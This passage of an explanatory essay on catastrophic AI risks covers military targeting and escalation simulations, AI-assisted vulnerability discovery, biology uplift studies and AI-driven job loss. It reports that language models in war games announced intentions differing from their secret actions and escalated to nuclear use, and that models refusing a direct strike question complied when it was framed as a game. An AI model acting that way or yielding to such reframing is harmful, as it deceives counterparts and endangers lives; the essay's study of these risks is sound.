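Minab suggests how military AI could cause many more wrongful deaths even if it is at least as accurate as people. Suppose, for illustration, that human analysts choose 100 targets a day and get 5% wrong, while an AI system chooses 1,000 and gets 2% wrong. The error rate falls by more than half, but wrong strikes rise from 5 to 20 a day. Errors may also repeat, because one faulty database or model can cause the same mistake in every unit that uses it, whereas analysts in separate units make different mistakes.

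The evidence for this route is the strongest of the four because armies already use such systems in war, but it is weaker as evidence of catastrophe. It would take nearly 7,000 strikes like Minab, at 150 deaths each, to kill a million people, the threshold Saeri and colleagues use.

### Escalation between opposing systems

A fight between automated systems could reach that threshold much sooner if it led to nuclear war. If each side's software responds to the other's moves in seconds, a minor clash may grow before any leader understands how it began. Slower responses give people a chance to question what they see. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false.

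No known war has escalated in this way, so the evidence comes mainly from simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both models announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, a model threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. Nuclear threats and strikes led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time. No model gave in or withdrew, though some reduced the level of violence.

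Deadlines had a large effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost every one it played against other models. When the scenario set a time limit, it escalated much further and won 75% of its games. A safety test without a deadline could therefore have been misleading.

Payne also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one without telling the opponent. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war, both times because an accident had escalated its choice from a lower level. Accidents can also escalate crises between humans, but fast automated systems may leave no time to explain the accident to the other side.

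A larger study found much less use of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country and wording and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

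GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't explain the whole gap. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single decision with no opponent to respond, while Payne's models faced a rival over many turns and often a deadline. Payne's scenarios also encouraged aggression by including a leader with a risk-tolerant style and, in some cases, a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. The danger seems to come more from interaction and pressure than from a general readiness to use nuclear weapons.

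Another experiment supports this reading. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports on 320 games between language models. Of the basic games, 65% ended in war. The share rose to 81% with more players, and to 100% when the models were told the game would last exactly ten rounds. Letting the players communicate made them more restrained.

All these studies tested models older than the best of late 2026, and a game may not show what a model would advise in a real crisis. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Human players might also escalate in such games, but in a simulated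 US-China crisis that Payne cites, language models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A model could still influence that decision by drafting the options, and its advice may be unreliable. For 24% of the escalation questions in the study by Jensen and colleagues, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an adviser who asked only once would not know that the answer could vary. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that there is currently no way to verify that an advanced model will not make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

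### A lower political cost of war

Hendrycks and colleagues argued in their 2023 overview that autonomous weapons would let an aggressive country attack without risking its own troops, and so with less scrutiny at home, where leaders have to answer for soldiers' deaths. Wars might then become more frequent, even if each one killed fewer people. An army that needs fewer soldiers also has fewer people who could refuse a ruler's orders, which could make it easier for the ruler to concentrate power.

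The evidence on whether autonomous weapons make war more likely is mostly indirect. Remotely piloted drones let the United States carry out strikes for years in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen with little risk to American pilots, and the strikes caused less controversy at home than a ground war probably would have. But Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with a conventional army, so fear of casualties doesn't reliably prevent war. Cheap drones have also helped Ukraine defend itself, and a country that can defend itself cheaply is a less tempting target. It is unclear which effect is larger.

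### Mass attacks by small groups

A group that flies drones by hand needs roughly one pilot for each drone in the air. Autonomy removes that limit, so a few people could launch thousands at once. Software could also pick out victims by their faces or uniforms. Jamming the pilot's signal, a common defence against drones, doesn't work if there is no pilot.

No small group is known to have carried out such an attack on a large scale. The organisers would have to buy, arm, store and launch the drones without anyone noticing. Suppose each drone costs $1,000 and one in ten kills someone. A group could then kill 1,000 people with 10,000 drones for $10 million. Such an attack would be among the worst terrorist attacks in history. Killing a million people would take 10 million drones and $10 billion, which only a state could manage. A biological weapon has no such limit, because an infection can spread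 without further effort by the attacker.

### The case for using such weapons

Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems could also save civilians. A machine doesn't panic, take revenge or shoot early to protect itself. It can hold its fire until the target is more certain, because losing a drone matters less than losing a soldier. Its sensors can also record its actions, which may help investigators. If these advantages hold in practice, banning the weapons would lead to more deaths.

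One reply is that precision doesn't help if the target is wrong. The Tomahawk that hit the school was a precision weapon. Another is that an army may use the improvement in accuracy to strike more often, as in the earlier example, where civilian harm rose despite better accuracy. It can also be harder to hold anyone responsible when the commander trusted the software, the developer left the decision to the commander and neither intended the result.

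AI systems could also be designed specifically to protect civilians. For example, software could compare new satellite images with a target list and warn that a former military building now has a playground. Such a system can only remove targets, so its false alarms would waste the army's time rather than kill people. Commanders would still have to act on its warnings. A fair test of either kind of system would compare total civilian deaths with and without it for the same military result, but no army has published such a comparison.

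### Where the law stands

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the existing laws of war apply to any weapon. They require commanders to distinguish civilians from lawful targets, take feasible precautions to verify what they are attacking, and avoid civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military advantage.

Countries have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026. Before the convention's review conference that November, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting them. At the midpoint of the meeting, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in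 favour of a legally binding instrument.

Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November without starting negotiations because Russia rejected the word "negotiate". Members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may or may not be binding, by 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker text to opposition from both the United States and Russia.

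Supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would avoid the veto, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither of those treaties. Inspectors would also struggle to verify compliance, since an autonomous drone and a piloted one may differ only in their software.

After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second, narrower version would allow a drone to choose its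 own victims once a person had started the operation.

No written statement released after the talks contained Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in control of military AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). In its account, China said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). To prevent another Minab, they would have to specify how long a reviewer gets for each target and what independent evidence the reviewer must see.

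## Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Unlike armed drones, a pathogen or a computer worm can spread by itself once released. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are older than modern AI, which may be why the usual short list of AI risks leaves them out, but experts rank them near the top, and AI developers test for them more than for almost anything else. According to Chin, the leading companies' tests of dangerous capabilities typically cover cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, and a group of weapons that includes biological ones.

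### Uplift

People broke into computers and grew dangerous germs long before chatbots existed, so researchers study how much AI adds to what someone could already do, which they call "uplift". To measure it, they randomly split people into two groups, one with AI and the internet and the other with only the internet, and give both the same tasks.

Suppose 2% of the internet group and 4% of the AI group succeed. AI has doubled the success rate, though 96% of its users still fail. If ten people in the world ever try, the expected number of successes rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Even that small an increase would matter a great deal for a weapon that could kill millions.

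The result also depends on who takes part. A model that explains the basics may greatly expand what a beginner can do but be useless to a specialist, while another may mainly save specialists time. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about which group gains more.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, and publishing some results could break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. So they use harmless tasks that need similar skills. For cyberattacks, most evidence comes from incident reports and from tests of models working alone. An incident report can show that a hacker used AI, but it rarely shows whether the attack would have failed without AI.

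### The race between finding flaws and fixing them

Many cyberattacks start with a flaw in a program. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. The defender has to find the same flaw, write a patch and get it installed on every affected machine.

AI has made the first step, finding software flaws, much faster for both attackers and defenders. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

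The public register of software flaws has grown accordingly. By 13 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). Another count, whose 2026 total was slightly lower, recorded 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of the increase.

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of these flaws, or 1,363 so far in 2026. That share has held steady while the total number of flaws has doubled, so attackers are exploiting about twice as many. They are also getting faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

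Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) likewise concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. It counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. Google's totals are far below VulnCheck's, presumably because the two use different criteria, but both are rising.

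Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI to exploit flaws that vendors have already patched than to discover new ones. A patch shows which lines of a program changed, which is a strong hint about the flaw, so publishing one also helps attackers until everyone has installed it. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

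Attackers do sometimes use AI to find new flaws. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first exploit for a previously unknown flaw that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google may have prevented that by discovering it first.

People still direct most cyberattacks. In November 2025, one AI developer reported that an attacker had used AI to automate 80–90% of an intrusion. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. AI systems at the time lost track of long operations and failed to recover from simple errors. These failings offer little reassurance, because they are the ones that developers of AI agents are working hardest to fix.

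### Anthropic's unfixed flaws

The best public record of the gap between finding and fixing comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. It gives selected companies and open-source projects access to Anthropic's Mythos model so that they can look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source software itself and publishes the totals. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November:

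| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that the firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Findings that reached the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Findings that maintainers have patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The fourth row includes 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside review. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck went through the individual entries in Anthropic's ledger and found 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that maintainers had received. Anthropic's own count of fixes is higher, but even by that count maintainers have patched only about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

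Glasswing's backlog of unfixed findings is growing. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity calculated that the project had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September and only 15 fixes. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else will find the flaw first. The ledger lists 1,654 duplicates, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* attributes many of them to its own models reporting the same flaw twice.

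There are too few people to check Anthropic's findings as fast as they come in, so the company has begun sending unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, assessed 34 of these reports and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the 94% of reviewed findings that the outside firms confirmed. The difference may be partly because the firms count real bugs that a maintainer would never bother to fix.

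AI may eventually write the patches as well. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complicated flaws. The models rarely fixed a flaw completely. They often closed one route into the program but left another open, or changed how the program behaved. Developers have since released stronger models, but someone who understands the program would still need to check their patches.

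### Does attack or defence gain more?

Anthropic's ledger makes defence look worse than it is, because it covers only open-source software. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that it omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. In May, Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had contained over five times as many patches as usual. Attackers have also made little use of the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck identified 442 published flaws credited to the company and knew of attacks on only two. A VulnCheck researcher judges in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) that AI so far helps people who study flaws more than people who exploit them.

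Defenders have an advantage in the long run, since they can search their own code before releasing it, and a flaw they fix properly stays fixed. But in the short run they have to fix many flaws, while an attacker needs only one. Attackers can also start using AI tools without waiting for a quality standard, whereas Bengio and colleagues say that critical services are slow to adopt AI security tools because there is no standard way to check the tools' quality.

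The most likely result is a wider gap in security between organisations. A large cloud company can patch its servers overnight and may end up safer than before. A hospital or water utility with old equipment and two technicians may not be able to, and every flaw that others find and publish adds to its risk. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive giving federal agencies three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. The deadline for each flaw depends on, among other things, whether the machine is reachable from the internet and whether attackers already use the flaw. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends that all security teams prioritise flaws this way instead of relying on severity scores alone.

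### How much AI helps a novice in biology

In 2025 several major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released models with extra safeguards against biological misuse. They had no definitive evidence that the models could help a novice make a weapon, but their tests couldn't rule it out. Bengio and colleagues conclude that AI can give detailed instructions and help explain failed experiments, and that novices find and understand such information faster with AI than with a search engine. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence that AI helps in practice mixed, because one developer's study found substantial help while earlier studies found little or none.

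*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), a recent controlled study, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Four of the tests had scores from experts working without AI, and novices with AI beat those scores on three. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

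*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week experiment in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had very little experience and worked on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had the best AI models of the time, without the usual safety filters. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

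AI did seem to help with parts of the work. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be zero or more than a doubling. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it, because so few people finished.

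The studies' results may differ because AI supplies knowledge much better than it teaches manual skill. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from a written description. Models also made errors that a novice couldn't recognise.

A modest uplift from AI could still matter in a project with many steps. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 10% chance of success, so the whole plan has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If AI makes every step 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance rises to about 5.4 in 100,000. If two of the steps depend on things AI can't provide, it rises only to about 2.7 in 100,000.

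Obtaining materials is the clearest example of such a step. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, whereas an attacker would need to obtain both without attracting attention. Screening orders for synthetic DNA therefore remains useful even if every chatbot can answer virology questions. The participants also never had to combine the tasks into one project.

The trial is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but much less so about later models. It didn't test trained biologists, who already have the manual skills. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

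### What can be repaired

A software company can write a patch within days and send it to machines worldwide. Nobody can recall a pathogen after its release, and even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed in record time, took most of a year while the virus kept spreading.

Cyberattacks can do permanent harm too, for example when patients die because a hospital's computers fail. But no cyberattack has killed anywhere near a million people. An attack that deadly would probably have to cut off power or water to a large population for weeks, while engineers worked to restore service the whole time.

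More people are also likely to attempt cyberattacks than biological attacks. Many criminals make money from cyberattacks, but few people have any reason to start a pandemic, which would also endanger their own family and allies. Cyberattacks are therefore more certain to cause harm, although the worst biological attack would do more damage than the worst cyberattack.

### What open-weight models change

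A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who make them. It can do neither with an open-weight model, because users can run their copies offline and remove the safeguards. It also can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

In cybersecurity, open-weight models help defenders as well as attackers, since a volunteer can scan a program without asking any company for access. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions could slow defensive work. Who gets a new capability first may matter more. If selected defenders have a strong model for a year before an equally strong open-weight model appears, they can use that year to fix the flaws the open-weight model would find. Project Glasswing gives defenders such a head start, but they lose much of it if most of the reported flaws are still waiting to be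 dealt with.

A head start is worth less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, because human bodies can't be patched like software. Governments could use the time to improve DNA screening, ventilation and antiviral drugs, but these all take longer than a software update. The case for withholding a model's weights is therefore stronger when the danger is biological. Developers can also leave data about pathogens out of a model's training, so that removing its safeguards reveals less.

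Specialised biological tools design proteins and other molecules, and many of the more dangerous ones are already open source. One study that Bengio and colleagues cite found that 23% of the best-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another looked at 375 such tools and found that only 3% had any safeguards.

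## Job loss and falling wages

Employers can legally replace staff with AI systems that work as intended, so most schemes that group risks by cause would class the resulting job losses as structural or systemic rather than as misuse or accidents. AI also makes goods cheaper and some workers more productive, which can create jobs. Whether workers lose overall depends on which effect is larger.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

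Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, enters invoices, chases late payments and explains the accounts to the owner. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use this model to separate the ways automation affects workers:

- The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people used to do.
- The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labour in the remaining tasks, because cheaper production lets firms sell more and leaves customers with money to spend elsewhere.
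- The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that people do better than machines.

Reinstatement, the creation of new kinds of work for people, has been large in the past. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But new work can be slow to arrive. In the same data, titles added during the 1980s made up only 3.8% of work in 1990, while those added during the 1990s made up 11.4% in 2000, 23 years after the first mass-market personal computers. The timing is uncertain, because another study using different job lists found the opposite trend, with new work falling from 8.2% in 1990 to 4.4% in 2000.

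New tasks for workers do not always make up for those lost to automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slow employment growth over the three decades before their study to faster displacement of workers by automation, slower creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth.

### When automation adds jobs to an occupation

Suppose all the tasks in an occupation take equal time, and AI takes over half of them at negligible cost. Each unit of output then needs half as much human work. Its price also halves if labour is the only other cost, wages stay the same and competition makes firms pass on the whole saving.

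The effect on employment depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. If *e* is constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^*e*. Each unit needs half the labour, so employment becomes ½ × 2^*e*, or 2^(*e* − 1), times its old level.

If *e* is 0.5, employment falls to about 0.71 times its old level. This might happen with tax preparation, since few people want a second tax return however cheap it is. If *e* is 1.5, employment rises to about 1.41 times its old level, as it might for custom software that many small firms want but can't afford. If *e* is 1, the two effects cancel out and employment stays the same.

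The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If firms face little competition and keep half the saving, the price falls by only a quarter, and employment drops to 0.77 of its old level even with *e* at 1.5. The formula also assumes that quality doesn't change and that everyone can do the remaining tasks, but someone who specialised in the automated half may not be able to.

Past growth in employment also doesn't reliably predict future employment. By the same reasoning, if AI takes over 90% of an occupation's tasks and *e* is 1.5, employment rises to 3.2 times its original level, but it would fall to zero if AI then learned the last 10%.

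### If AI can also do the new tasks

People who lost work to earlier machines could move to tasks the machines couldn't do. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) argue that if work is divided finely enough, into "atomistic" tasks close to basic functions of the brain, new jobs only recombine these tasks. Writing prompts for a chatbot was a new job, for example, but it consisted of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it. An AI system that could do all the atomistic tasks could therefore do any new job made from them.

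Korinek and Suh define AGI as AI that can perform every task humans can, and simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year but never reaches zero | Rise roughly in step with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | AI can do every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before AI reaches the last task |
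| Aggressive AGI | AI can do every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | AI takes over many tasks quickly, but a long tail remains | Collapse early, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages can collapse before automation is complete because displaced workers crowd into the tasks that remain. Eventually there are too many people for those tasks, and some have to compete directly with machines. Wages then fall to the cost of using a machine for the same work. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, that wage is about 64% below the starting wage.

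Investment pushes wages up, because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable, just as more ovens do for a baker's work. In the fourth scenario, wages recover because investment catches up with automation. Workers' pay therefore depends on how fast automation happens as well as how far it eventually goes.

### The strongest replies

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) makes the most careful optimistic argument. It assumes that AI can eventually do all work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. In its model, people still earn wages because replacing them with computers costs money. Total wages also can't end up below their pre-AI level. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce and be better off.

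The argument assumes that markets are competitive and that only labour and computing power are scarce. Workers in the zone might also need land or energy, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo thinks AI would expand the supply of both. The guarantee covers only total wages, so some workers could still lose badly.

Replying in *Discussion* (2025), Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian call the benefit to workers "much less assured". They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is the same with no automation as with full automation, so Restrepo's result holds. But today's wage is far higher than that, because existing machines need people to work alongside them. Workers could lose that whole gain and Restrepo's result would still hold.

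Another reply is that people will pay for the human element itself. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to shift to a "relational sector", where part of the value of a good or service comes from the particular person who provides it. Imas compares this to the earlier move of 40% of the American workforce from farms to factories and offices. Restrepo is more doubtful, and asks whether parents would refuse a far better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked a human touch. Thompson and colleagues counter with the example of sport, where it is hard to see how any amount of computing would replace an athlete. Both examples are convincing, so the strength of this reply depends on how much of people's spending resembles sport rather than medicine.

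Some economists appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. On this view, AI would concentrate on the work where its lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. *Why I'm worried about job loss* objects that the principle implies some human work stays valuable, but does not determine how many jobs there will be or what they will pay.

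Wages can rise even while labour's share of national income falls, if the economy grows fast enough. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would raise average wages while reducing labour's share, though inequality might grow and pay could fall in some sectors. Restrepo expects total wages to stop growing while output keeps growing, so that labour's share approaches zero in the long run.

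### What payroll and tax records show

We can't tell from these models whether AI has begun to displace workers. The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month up to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and compares employment in the more and less exposed ones.

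The study found no widespread job loss. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in those two fifths was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

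The gap comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals, and base pay has hardly adjusted. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them, as one would expect if AI were the cause. It also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and it shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. It is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations.

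In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard found that the effects of chatbots on earnings and hours were close to zero. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces about their use of chatbots in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official employment records. They then used a "difference-in-differences" design, which compares changes among people or workplaces that adopted chatbots with changes among those that did not. A revised version of the paper rules out effects larger than 2% after two years, even in early-career jobs.

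Humlum and Vestergaard's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), from the same project, again found no effect on earnings or hours, although most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots. But employers had added tasks such as checking AI output, and according to a summary of the paper, chatbot users were somewhat more likely to move into better-paid occupations.

The American and Danish results could both be correct. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations, so they would detect a fall in hiring across a whole occupation. The Danish study would miss that fall if workplaces without chatbots cut hiring equally, for example because they expected to need fewer juniors soon. The American data also run to mid-2026, so they include some use of AI agents. However, something other than AI may explain the American gap. The Danish study is better evidence about the effect of adopting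 early chatbots, and the American study is better evidence that young people in exposed occupations are now having trouble finding work.

### Counting layoffs

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, whereas American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month.

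The count includes only announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI. It misses unfilled vacancies and teams that shrink as people leave, even though reduced hiring is the main change in the ADP data. Goldman used its own model to estimate the net effect, and put the loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres has risen by 319,000 since 2022 relative to the normal trend, but those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

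Companies' explanations are unreliable too. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted a record 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, but only 1,265 in October. A fall in AI's ability to replace people can't explain a drop that large. A few large announcements may explain the peak, and companies may also have changed how they describe their cuts. A chief executive may tell investors that AI has made the firm efficient rather than admit that sales are poor, or may avoid mentioning AI for fear of a backlash.

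Even an honest company may not know whether AI caused its layoffs. Suppose a translation agency that uses no AI loses a third of its customers to a rival that does, and dismisses ten translators. The agency records the cause as weak demand, but the translators would still have their jobs if AI had not improved. Another firm might dismiss ten people to pay for data centres before AI can do their work. Attributing a layoff properly requires an estimate of what would have happened without AI, which no employer can observe.

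National figures are even harder to interpret. The United States lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Unemployment fell to 4.0%, but only because about 178,000 people left the labour force. Wages had risen by 3% over the year and prices by 3.7%, so the average worker could buy less.

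CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the stall to high interest rates and inflation. One economist called the jobs report "awesomely strong", because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one, while another called it "shockingly weak". A month earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) had reported a gain of 165,000 jobs for October. The November figures are compatible with some displacement by AI, but they aren't evidence of it.

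### From hardship to catastrophe

Losing a job can do lasting damage even when the economy recovers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman's research on displaced workers suggests those aged 35 and over suffer most, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. Young people seem to have more trouble getting hired, while older people lose more when they are dismissed.

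Job loss and falling wages are harms to cushion rather than prevent, as long as other work exists and the people who gain from AI can compensate those who lose. The $100 billion threshold that Saeri and colleagues use for catastrophic harm is too low to mark the point where cushioning is no longer enough. If 1.7 million people each lost $60,000 in pay, the total would exceed $100 billion, but a rich country could replace all that income for a year.

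Job loss becomes a catastrophic risk if most people's labour loses its value faster than societies can arrange another source of income. Governments that depend on taxing wages would then lose revenue just when more people needed help. Mass poverty could lead to political breakdown, which would be the most likely cause of deaths on a catastrophic scale. The harm could become permanent if people who no longer earned anything also lost the means to demand a share of what the economy produces, since rulers would need their work and taxes less.

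A 19% gap among one group of young workers is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that most people's wages are about to collapse. It doesn't rule out a collapse either, because wages rise before they fall in Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario.

Markets might not slow automation in time. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that a firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving but bears only part of the cost when that worker stops spending. Falling wages should slow automation by making people cheaper relative to machines, but they also increase the damage to other firms relative to the private gain. If a worker costs $50,000 and an AI system $10,000, halving the wage cuts the saving from $40,000 to $15,000, or by 63%, but cuts the lost spending by only about half. The problem would be smaller if the owners of AI spent their profits or the state replaced the lost wages.

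### Replacing income or preserving bargaining power

Unemployment benefits and retraining suit people who can move to other work, but retraining achieves little if AI can soon do the new job too. For that case, Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns.

A growing economy could afford to compensate workers for lost wages. Suppose output is 100 and workers earn 66 of it, as at the start of Korinek and Suh's simulations. In their baseline scenario, growth eventually reaches 18% a year, a rate that triples output in under seven years. If output is 300 and wages have fallen by 64%, to about 24, the state could restore workers' old income with a transfer of 42, or 14% of output. Many governments already collect more than twice that share in taxes. Compensation would be harder for a country whose workers compete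 with AI systems owned and run abroad, because the country might have little of the new income to tax.

The transfer replaces workers' pay but not the power that came with it. Workers who can strike can demand better terms, but people who live on a state payment depend on others being willing to continue it. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, and those owners would be the people paying the tax. A universal income strengthens workers who still have jobs, since they can afford to quit, but threatening to quit gives them no leverage once their employer no longer needs them.

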